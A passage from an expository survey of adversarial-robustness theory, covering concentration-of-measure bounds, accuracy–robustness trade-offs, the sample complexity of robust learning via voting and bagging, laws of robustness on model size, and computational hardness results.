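Gaussians and spheres satisfy the condition, so Dohmatob can recover several of the other theorems as special cases. But the result is alarming only if σ is small compared with the length of a typical input. If a class varies a lot in even one direction, σ has to be large enough to cover that variation. Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, does vary a lot in a few directions.

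The remaining two theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors, which makes them look stronger. They can do so because they count an attack as successful whenever it pushes an input across the classifier's boundary, even if the altered input now belongs to the other class. If the correct label of our 10,000 numbers were the sign of the first number, half of all inputs would lie within 0.67 of the boundary, so even the correct rule would often fail by this standard, as the sensor's rule did.

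Fawzi and colleagues assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of *d* standard normal numbers into an image, with small changes in the numbers making only small changes in the image. The Gaussian inequality applies to the list, and smoothness extends the conclusion to the image. If the image moves by at most *L* for each unit that the list moves, and no class covers more than half of the images, then an alteration of length 2*L* changes the classifier's answer on more than 80% of images. After suitable scaling, a typical image has length about √*d*, so the alteration is relatively small if *d* is large and *L* is not. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two accurate classifiers share most of these alterations, which helps explain why attacks crafted on a substitute model often work on the real target.

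Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume instead that no class is packed too densely. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each of its *n* values between 0 and 1. Let *U* be the highest density of a class, where *U* = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class no more than half of the cube, a random member is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a different answer with probability at least

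1 − *U* exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For *U* = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where opposite corners are 55 apart.

The result depends heavily on *U*. Suppose every pixel value in class A lies in the darker half of its range. The class then occupies 1/2^3072 of the cube, so *U* is at least 2^3072 and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. A guarantee at small ε would be false, because if the values in class B all lie in the brighter half, a rule based only on average brightness separates the two classes, and an attacker needs a change of length about 14 to fool it on a typical image. High dimension helps the defender here because the evidence from thousands of pixels adds up.

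Shafahi and colleagues also use MNIST's handwritten digits to show that extra dimensions do not by themselves make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but they prove that the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the images, stays the same. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to nearly the same number of dimensions. They attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, which vary in more ways than digits do.

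All these distances are Euclidean. Many experiments instead limit the change to each pixel, and the cube theorem guarantees much less against that attacker. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not fix this. In the example with 10,000 numbers, the errors depended only on the first number. Changing every number by 0.06 raises the first by only 0.06, which increases the robust error from 1% to about 1.2%. If the errors had depended equally on all 10,000 numbers, changing each by 0.023 would have been enough to cause errors on half of all inputs. Dohmatob states a version of the theorem for this attacker in which the critical change shrinks with the square root of the dimension. That version implies that changing each number by just over 0.06 would defeat the classifier on about 99% of inputs, which the example contradicts. The Euclidean version is unaffected.

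*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same geometry to the network. It proves that convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The theorem sets no upper limit on the network's width, but it does not cover trained networks, because training changes the weights.

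### Existence is not discovery

The concentration theorems show that a short alteration exists, but they don't limit how hard it may be to find. For example, suppose an input's first number is 0 and an alteration succeeds only if it raises that number to at least 2.33. In 10,000 dimensions, an alteration of length 4.66, twice the minimum needed, succeeds in a random direction with probability below one in 10^600.

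Attackers do much better than this because they do not search at random. With the network's parameters, an attacker can use the gradient to find the right direction in one step. With queries alone, an attacker could submit random inputs until one is misclassified (about 100 tries), find the boundary between that input and the target by repeated halving, and then measure the boundary's tilt one coordinate at a time. At around ten queries per coordinate, this takes about 100,000 queries. But a flat boundary is especially easy to learn. The theorems also hold for error sets so irregular that neither method would work. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty as one way a defender might escape, and Dohmatob also suggests that theorists may be too generous in allowing attackers unlimited queries.

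### Are real images concentrated?

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption on real images. They looked for the error set that would be best for a defender, meaning one that has at least a given probability but grows as little as possible when the attacker may alter the images. For per-pixel attacks, they found dense clusters of training images, drew a box around each, and made everything outside the boxes the error set. To cause an error on an image inside a box, an attacker must move it out of the box without changing any pixel by more than the permitted amount. They then measured the growth of the error set on test images. For Euclidean attacks, they built the error set from balls.

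They then compared these sets with robust networks of similar ordinary error.

| Images and permitted change | Best error set found, before and after attack | Trained robust network, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |

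In the first row the network is close to the best set, so concentration might explain most of its remaining weakness, but it cannot do so in the other two rows. The clearest contrast with the Gaussian case is CIFAR-10 with Euclidean changes of 0.49, where an error set of 5.14% grew to only 5.83%. If the 3,072 values in each image had varied independently, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.25, every error set of that size would have grown to at least 63%.

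The search may have missed even better sets, so the true geometric limit could be lower still. But these figures describe error sets, and to match them a learner would need to classify every input inside the boxes correctly. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding such a classifier may be much harder or even infeasible.

Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap by a different method. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10, estimated its smoothness, and calculated that, for any classifier, alterations of no more than 10% of an image's length can change the label of at least a quarter of images. For an adversarially trained network, 0.2% was enough. The 10% figure depends on how well the generator imitates real photographs, but it is 50 times the 0.2%, so this bound leaves much of the network's vulnerability unexplained.

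Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, describe what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier resists changes of length ε on nearly all members of a class. Those members must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to the class, and in high dimensions almost all the volume of a region is near its surface. Shrinking a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions by just 0.01 leaves less than one ten-trillionth of its volume. So the class must be confined to a tiny part of the space. (Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing, because concentration of measure is what helps the attacker.)

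Confining each class to a small region is not sufficient for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and members of one class rarely fall within 2ε of another's region. The classifier gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region. They also construct data on a sphere for which a flat boundary is robust. This does not contradict the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees nothing for this data because the density has no upper limit. Photographs surely meet the requirement that each class occupy a small region, since an image with random pixel values almost never looks like a cat. It is harder to tell whether the classes are far enough apart and whether a learner can find the regions.

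Human vision seems to be both accurate and robust on natural images. Changing every pixel in a photo of a cat slightly doesn't make people mistake it for a lorry. This is decent evidence that such a classifier can exist, but nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so people have never faced the white-box attacks that defeat neural networks. People also supply the labels, which guarantees some of the agreement between human judgement and the "correct" answer. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore doesn't show that a robust classifier could be as accurate as the best fragile one.

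### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which a classifier must give up some robustness to exceed 95% accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of many weak features equals the label times a small number, plus standard normal noise. Suppose the small number is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 cannot disguise the strong feature, but can shift the average of the weak ones from about +0.03 to about −0.03 when the label is +1. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class.

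A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. On 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features usually point to the right one. The classifier must therefore choose the label favoured by the weak features on at least four fifths of this group. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs indistinguishable from this group, but their weak features now favour the wrong label. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, so it labels at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs, correctly. If some of its ordinary errors fall outside the 5% group, this limit is even lower. In general, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ.

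A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both with and without the attack. Robustness is therefore possible on this task, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by about five percentage points, no matter how much data is available.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* argues that the attack in this example (2018) does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the evidence favours the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is giving the best answer for the input it receives. This is again the dispute over whose label counts. If the attacker only disguises an input, the original label is still correct, and the defender still has to trade accuracy for robustness.

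Such a conflict does not seem to arise in common image datasets, because images of different classes are well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while attackers in standard experiments may change each value by at most 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094 after three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 are removed, and the limit on attackers is the same. MNIST and a subset of ImageNet are also well separated.

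If every possible image of one class is at least 2*r* from every possible image of another, a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image that an attacker moves by less than *r* stays within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from all others, so the rule classifies it correctly.

The argument is weakest where it generalises from the images in a dataset to all possible images. In high dimensions, random points are far apart even when the classes they come from touch. The 10,000 points that Gilmer and colleagues drew from a single sphere were at least 1.25 apart, so they would have looked well separated even if the two halves of the sphere had different labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. A better reason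 to believe that the classes are separated is that changing each pixel value by 0.031 rarely turns a recognisable cat into anything else. The rule of labelling an input by its nearest image also requires knowledge of every possible image, and a learner with only the training images may find that the nearest one belongs to the wrong class.

Adversarial training does reduce accuracy in practice, as the CIFAR-10 figures showed, but the effect depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits when there were few training examples, and that the benefit disappeared as the training set grew. They think robust training prevents a network from using fragile features that help on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on their training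 images than on new ones, both with and without an attack. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved accuracy both with and without an attack. If they are right, a rule that is both accurate and robust exists for these images, but the networks failed to learn it from their training examples.

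## Does robust learning need more data or larger models?

If an accurate and robust rule for photographs exists but networks fail to learn it, the training set or the network may be too small. Two proofs from 2026 show that on the hardest distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The learner has to combine many rules by vote to achieve this. On some easier distributions, robust learning still needs far more examples than ordinary learning does. Model size can matter because a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than just to fit it.

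### A simple class that defeats robust training

In ordinary learning, empirical risk minimisation works for every class of finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust empirical risk minimisation can fail even on a class of VC dimension 1, the same dimension as threshold classifiers.

A small version of their example has six inputs, A to F, which all have the correct label 1 and whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each rule in the class gives label 0 to one altered version of each of two inputs, such as A and D, and label 1 to everything else. The two altered versions labelled 0 are the rule's flaws. The class has one rule for each of the 15 pairs of inputs, and no two rules share a flaw. Its VC dimension is only 1, because no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels.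 Two flaws of the same rule always get the same label, and two flaws of different rules never both get 0.

Now suppose only four of the six inputs ever occur, all equally often. The rule with flaws at the other two has a robust error of zero. A learner that has seen only A and B can avoid rules with flaws at those inputs, but then both flaws must lie among C, D, E and F, and its data don't show which two of these occur. On average, one flaw lands on an input that occurs, so the average robust error is 1/4. Ordinary learning is trivial here because all 15 rules are right on every unaltered input.

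More examples would solve this small problem, but a learner with *m* examples fails in the same way on a version with 3*m* inputs. Montasser and colleagues joined versions of every size into a single class of VC dimension 1. For every proper learner, meaning one that must return a rule from the class, no sample size is enough to learn this class on every distribution.

A learner can avoid this problem by returning a rule from outside the class. In the example, a majority vote of any three different rules is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that such a learner, called improper, can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner uses boosting, which trains rules one after another and gives more weight each time to the altered inputs that earlier rules got wrong.

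The number of examples in their guarantee grows with *d* × *D*, where *d* is the VC dimension and *D* is the dual VC dimension. The dual reverses the roles of rules and inputs, so *D* is the size of the largest set of rules for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input. For linear rules *D* is about the same as *d*, but in the worst case it is 2^(*d*+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when *d* is 10.

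An attacker can also make learning easier. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, only the two rules that give every input the same label can have zero robust error. If one of them does, the learner can identify it from a single labelled example, even if the class contains every possible rule and so has infinite VC dimension.

### Voting removes the extra cost in data

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) replaced the exponential bound with a linear one and used a much simpler learner. Bagging, a technique from 1996, trains rules on many random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. In Montasser's version, each run resamples an initial portion of the data with replacement, keeping its size the same, and finds a rule with no robust errors on the resampled examples.

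A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof for a variant that keeps each training example with probability 1/2. They also obtained the optimal rate when no rule in the class is perfect. The table gives the number of examples that is enough, up to constant factors, to come within η of the best robust error in the class with probability 1 − δ. (The 2019 row leaves out logarithms and the dependence on δ.)

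| | Some rule in the class is perfect | No rule in the class is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | (*d* + log(1/δ))/η | (*d* + log(1/δ))/η² |
| Robust learning, 2019 | *dD*/η | *dD*/η² |
| Robust learning, August 2026 | (*d* + log(1/δ))/η | about *d*/η², times logarithms |
| Robust learning, September 2026 | (*d* + log(1/δ))/η | (*d* + log(1/δ))/η² |

No guarantee that covers all perturbation sets can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case in which *U*(*x*) contains only *x*.

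Hanneke and Shaeiri also show how the two columns are connected. If *B* is the best robust error in the class and *c* = (*d* + log(1/δ))/*m*, their learner's robust error is at most

*B* + *C*(√(*Bc*) + *c*),

where *C* is a constant. Suppose that *C* is 1 and *c* is 0.001. If the class contains a perfect rule, the limit is 0.001. If the best rule has a robust error of 0.10, like the best threshold for the sensor, the limit is 0.111.

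Voting helps because robustly trained rules tend to make mistakes on different inputs. For many new examples, a single rule may misclassify some input in the perturbation set, and an attacker needs only one such input. To fool a vote, the attacker needs an altered input that at least half of the rules misclassify.

The benefit of voting can be large even when every perturbation set is finite. If no set has more than *k* members, one run of robust training is enough, but the known guarantee requires about log *k* times as many examples as ordinary learning. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 has 17 choices for most of them, so the natural logarithm of *k* is about 8,700. Montasser removes this factor by voting. The 2019 paper showed that proper learners cannot always avoid a factor of log *k*, but did not establish whether this affects any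 realistic family of neural networks.

### Why only a few examples can fail

The central step in Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a counting argument that applies when some rule in the class makes no robust errors on the sample. A sample of *m* examples has 2^*m* subsets, and for each subset, robust training returns a rule that makes no robust errors on it.

The next step is to remove each example in turn and take a vote among the rules from all subsets of the remaining examples. The vote fails if an attacker could fool it by altering the removed example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the number of failures, *q*, is at most 60*d*, however large the sample is.

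The removed example was not used to build the vote, so it tests the vote as well as a new example would. On average, the vote's robust error is at most 60*d*/*m*. For a class of VC dimension *d* = 2 and a sample of *m* = 12,000, this bound is 1%.

For each failure, we choose one altered version of the removed example on which the vote was wrong and call it the example's witness. The proof then has two steps.

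1. Many subsets produce rules with many errors. Half of all subsets leave out any given failed example. At least half of those produce a rule that is wrong on its witness, since otherwise the vote would have been right. Each witness therefore fools the rules from at least a quarter of all subsets, and the average rule is wrong on at least *q*/4 of the *q* witnesses. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on at least *q*/5 of them. If a fraction *s* of subsets produce bad rules, the average number of errors is at most *sq* + (1 − *s*)*q*/5. This can reach *q*/4 only if *s* is at least 1/16.

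2. No single pattern with many errors can occur often. A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits a class of VC dimension *d* to at most (*eq*/*d*)^*d* patterns of right and wrong answers on *q* fixed points, provided that *q* is at least *d*. Some pattern must therefore account for at least 2^*m* / (16(*eq*/*d*)^*d*) of the subsets with bad rules, and it contains at least *q*/5 errors. But a rule trained on an example is right on all of its allowed alterations, including the witness. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out the same *q*/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(*m* − *q*/5) subsets do so.

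Comparing the two counts gives

2^(*q*/5) ≤ 16(*eq*/*d*)^*d*.

The left side grows exponentially with *q*, while the right side grows only as a power of *q*. At *q* = 60*d*, the left side is 4,096^*d* and the right side is about 16 × 163^*d*. Even for *d* = 1, the left side is larger, at 4,096 against roughly 2,600, so the inequality fails at *q* = 60*d* and for every larger *q*.

The perturbation sets affect the proof only through the choice of witnesses. Once these are chosen, the class is applied to *q* fixed points, as in ordinary learning, so it does not matter whether a perturbation set has two members or infinitely many. The vote is essential in the first step because it guarantees that many rules are wrong on the same witness.

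### How many rules have to vote

Training rules on a random selection of subsets is enough. Training on every subset is infeasible, since a sample of 100 has about 10^30 of them. In Montasser's version, the number of training runs is of order *D* + log(1/δ), regardless of sample size. The 2019 learner needed on the order of *m*^*d* runs, which is 10^30 for *m* = 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of *d* = 10. Bagging can also train its rules in parallel, whereas boosting must train them one at a time.

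Montasser proved that the dependence on *D* is unavoidable in general if the learner can use the class only by running robust training. For every *d* and every sample size, there are classes with the largest possible *D* on which any learner that makes fewer than *D* runs can, with probability at least 1/3, have a robust error above 1/5, even though the class contains a perfect rule. For a VC dimension of 10, 2,046 runs may be too few. In ordinary learning, three runs and a majority vote are enough for the optimal rate.

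The proof uses a class so large that the sample leaves many candidates for the perfect rule, and fewer than *D* runs will almost certainly fail to return it. For any collection of fewer than *D* returned rules, there are also two inputs that receive the same label from each returned rule but opposite labels from the perfect rule. However the learner combines the returned rules, it cannot determine which input should get which label. An attacker can turn a new example into whichever of the two inputs shares its correct label, and the learner's answer is then wrong about half the time. More training examples do not help, because the construction always has enough unseen regions to contain such a pair.

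These classes are artificial. For linear rules, *D* equals *d*, so the guarantee needs a number of runs proportional to the number of dimensions. That is still thousands of runs for CIFAR-10 images, and training a large network robustly even once takes a lot of computation.

### Why two Gaussian clusters still need more data

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which ordinary learning needs one example, while robust learning needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimension.

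The task has two classes, +1 and −1, whose centres are opposite points in *n* dimensions. Suppose *n* is 10,000 and each coordinate of the centre of class +1 is either 1 or −1. An example is the centre of its class plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate. The learner takes a single example, reverses its sign if it belongs to class −1, and uses it as an estimate of the centre of class +1. It then assigns a new input to class +1 if the dot product of the input and the estimate is positive, and to class −1 otherwise.

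Each coordinate of this estimate is mostly noise, but that noise is independent of the noise in a new input. The random contributions therefore largely cancel, while the contributions from the centre add up. For a new member of class +1, the sum is typically about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, the best attack moves each coordinate against the sign of the estimate. The estimate's coordinates have an average size of about 4.1, so the attack lowers the sum by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or a little over 10,000, and about half of new inputs get the wrong label. The noise in the estimate no longer cancels out, because the attacker chooses the sign of each change based on the estimate.

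Averaging four examples halves the noise in the estimate. The attack then lowers the sum by only about 5,400, and the robust error is well below 1%. The gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust learning is modest here but grows with the dimension. With 100 million dimensions and a noise level of 50, one example is still enough for ordinary learning, while this learner needs more than 100 to withstand the same attack.

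Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better than averaging. For attacks that change each coordinate by up to ε, with ε at most 1/4, averaging needs at most on the order of ε²√*n* examples. At the highest noise level they consider, any learner with fewer than about ε²√*n*/log *n* examples has a robust error close to 1/2, about the same as always giving the same answer. More computing power would not help, because the sample does not contain enough information.

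The 2026 results are compatible with this because they describe the hardest distribution. Linear rules in *n* dimensions have a VC dimension of about *n*, so the distribution-free bound is of order *n* for both ordinary and robust learning. The Gaussian clusters are much easier, requiring one example for ordinary learning and √*n* for robust learning, both below the bound. An attacker can therefore greatly raise the data requirement on an easy distribution, but can raise the worst-case requirement by no more than a constant factor. A defender faces one particular distribution, which is probably not the hardest. If the defender has only just enough data for ordinary accuracy, the Gaussian result is the better guide to how much more data robustness may require.

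The size of the gap also depends on the kind of rule the learner uses. In a second task, every value is 1 or −1 and matches a template for its class slightly more than half the time, say 60% of the time with 10,000 values per input. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. A linear rule learned from one example fails on most inputs if the attacker can shift each value by 0.05, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to linear rules needs many more examples to be robust. But a learner can first round each value back to 1 or −1. Shifts smaller than 1 then have no effect, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to be robust.

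Their experiments on photographs are consistent with a data shortage. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy kept rising with more training data after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its whole training set correctly but only 47% of new images. More data might cure this failure to generalise, but Yang and colleagues' improvements with dropout suggest that the training method also matters.

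### Fitting noise smoothly takes more parameters

A vote of 2,000 networks has 2,000 times as many parameters as one network, so part of what robustness requires may be a larger model. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting and using a larger single model may be related ways to provide the capacity robustness needs, but they do not prove that the two are equivalent.

The best-known result about model size concerns smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant *L* is the maximum rate at which its output changes as its input moves. If a model outputs +1 or −1 on its training examples and decides by the sign of its output, an attacker must move a training example by at least 1/*L* to change the decision, so a small *L* guarantees some robustness.

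Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits noisy labels cannot have a small *L* unless it is large. For *m* examples in *n* dimensions, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, and a model with *p* parameters, their law is roughly

*L* ≥ √(*mn*/*p*).

This leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the noise. About *m* parameters are enough to fit *m* labels, by the usual counting of equations and unknowns, but a model of that size has an *L* of at least about √*n*. To keep *L* near 1, the model needs about *mn* parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, about 60,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, but keeping *L* near 1 takes about 47 million.

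The proof depends on concentration of measure. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and consider one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, fixed before the data are seen. The inputs where it outputs +1 are at least 2/*L* from those where it outputs −1. In a concentrated distribution, two sets that far apart cannot both be large, and the smaller has probability at most about exp(−*n*/*L*²). Roughly half of the *m* examples have the label that this function rarely gives, so the chance that it fits them all is at most about exp(−*mn*/*L*²), ignoring constants. The chance that some function in a family of *N* fits them all is at most *N* times this bound. A model with *p* parameters behaves like a family with log *N* of about *p*, so it is likely to contain a smooth fit only if *p* is at least about *mn*/*L*².

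The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can place a separate smooth bump at each training point, with a height equal to its label. Recording the positions and labels of *m* points in *n* dimensions takes *m*(*n* + 1) parameters. This function is useless on new inputs because it outputs zero almost everywhere away from the training points, so a smooth fit to the training data does not guarantee a low robust error.

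The law also implies less about attacks than its name suggests. *L* measures how steep a function is at its steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still be almost flat on average. Even when *L* is large, an attacker may be unable to reach a steep place from most inputs. The law applies only to models that fit noisy labels more closely than a correct rule could. Without noise, a small, smooth rule might fit all the labels. Bubeck and Sellke mention that a defender can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid it.

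Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and stressed that the comparison was speculative. In those experiments robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Real images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced *n* with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and predicted 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they predicted 10 billion to 100 billion, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. This prediction is fragile because it assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, while an estimate cited in the same paper is about 40. With 40, the law requires only about 560 million parameters, which networks of that time already had.

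Several papers from 2026 extend the law.

- Bubeck and Sellke assumed that a network's weights are not extremely large, and showed that the law can fail for networks with three layers if they are. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer networks built from straight-line pieces obey it, up to a logarithm, whatever their weights. A smooth fit then takes roughly one neuron for each training example.
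- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended it to distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, at the same rate as long as the model is not too large for the sample.
- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derived a version for classifiers, which need on the order of *mn* parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions.

All three give necessary conditions. Peter also cites work on random-feature models (networks in which training adjusts only the last layer) that remain fragile at any size.

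Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust error on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question. It first shows that fitting noise smoothly creates a gap between training and test results. Suppose noise keeps any model's squared error on new data at 0.10 or more, a particular model has a squared error of 0.04 on its training data, and an attacker can change its output by at most 0.05. Under attack, the model's training error is at most (0.2 + 0.05)², or about 0.06, but its test error is still at least 0.10. In this setting, robust error on the training data therefore understates robust error on new data.

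They then derive lower bounds on *L* from the gap. For arbitrary distributions, the bound grows as *m*^(1/*n*), the same order that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had found without considering attacks on new inputs. This growth is very slow in high dimensions. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, *m*^(1/*n*) is about 1.01. For functions with low error, More and colleagues' bound also depends on how far the attacker may move an input. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so no general theorem yet connects a model's size to its robust error on new data.

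### What the optimal rates assume

The guarantees of 2026 concern robust error on new data directly, and three assumptions limit what a defender can conclude from them.

The learner must know the perturbation set, which is reasonable for small pixel changes but not for rewordings of a forbidden request. Montasser discusses earlier work in which the learner instead calls an attack procedure that finds an alteration that fools the model whenever one exists. The number of calls in that guarantee grows with the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force by presenting examples one at a time. This number is infinite for thresholds on a continuous line, because the opponent can keep presenting points inside the interval where the learner is still unsure.

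The class must also contain a rule with low robust error, since the guarantees only ensure a result close to the best in the class. For the sensor, even unlimited data would leave the robust error at 0.10. For photographs, nobody knows the lowest robust error that a given network architecture can reach. If that error is high, the defender needs a different class, which may require more data.

Finally, the learner must perform robust training exactly. Both proofs treat this as a single step, however much computation it takes, and Montasser's learner is efficient whenever that step is, at least when the class contains a perfect rule. Adversarial training, the practical substitute, can miss the worst alteration of an example. If it misses the witness, a rule trained on that example may still be wrong on the witness, and the bound of 60*d* no longer follows.

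## Does limited computing power hurt defenders more than attackers?

Limited computing power can hurt either side, depending on the task. Under standard assumptions, there are tasks where a robust rule exists and a modest sample is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can find it. There are also tasks where adversarial inputs exist but no efficient attacker can find them. Theorists designed both kinds of task to show that these situations are possible, and nobody has shown that tasks involving photographs or text resemble either. For Gaussian data, an algorithm from 2026 learns robust rules almost as fast as ordinary learning. The defender's disadvantage is clearest for filters around language models, which usually have to use less computing power than the model they guard.

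"Efficient" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

### Data can identify a rule that no algorithm finds

The guarantees for voting counted robust training as a single step, however long it takes. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) asked whether that step might be the real obstacle. They listed four possible reasons why classifiers are easy to fool: no robust rule exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

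They used a counting argument to argue that a shortage of data is not the obstacle. Suppose a learner has a list of 2^1000 candidate rules, at least one of which has no robust errors. A candidate with robust error above 1% has at most a 0.99^*m* chance of making no robust errors on *m* random examples. After 70,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate still has no robust errors on them is below one in 10,000. So 70,000 examples are enough to identify a good rule, but a learner that checks the candidates one by one may need 2^1000 checks.

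Many classes allow a shortcut: a learner can find a threshold, for example, without testing every possible cut-off. To show that some tasks have no shortcut, Bubeck and colleagues used the statistical-query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, it queries the average of some quantity over the data distribution and receives an answer with a small error. Most standard learning methods work this way, including gradient descent, where each step depends on an average over the examples.

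Their task hides the difference between two classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. A simplified version has one hidden direction. Along that direction, points in class A lie near −1 or 1 equally often, while points in class B lie near 0 two thirds of the time and near −1.73 or 1.73 otherwise. In every other direction, both classes are standard normal noise.

Anyone who knows the hidden direction can separate the classes, because the two sets of values are at least about 0.73 apart. A learner that doesn't know the direction has very little information to find it with, because both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0 along it, just like the noise. But the average fourth power would reveal the difference, since it is about 1 for A and 3 for B. The full construction therefore uses more values per class, so that many more averages match, and more hidden directions,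 so that the classes are further apart.

In *d* dimensions, there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices of the hidden directions, and each query can detect only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of *d*, even if the answers are extremely precise.

So far the task is hard even without an attacker. The construction then adds one more coordinate, equal to 0 for class A and to a small number ρ for class B. Ordinary learning becomes trivial, because the learner only has to read that coordinate. But an attacker who can move an input by ρ can erase the difference, so the learner has to find the hidden directions after all. A number of examples proportional to *d* would be enough to identify a robust rule.

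The proof does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as those that give an input the label of its nearest neighbour, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too. The robust rule also withstands only modest changes to an input. The size of these changes grows slightly more slowly than √(log *d*), while a typical input has length about √*d*.

### Hard tasks from cryptography

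A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removed both limitations by using a cryptographic assumption. Its construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string.

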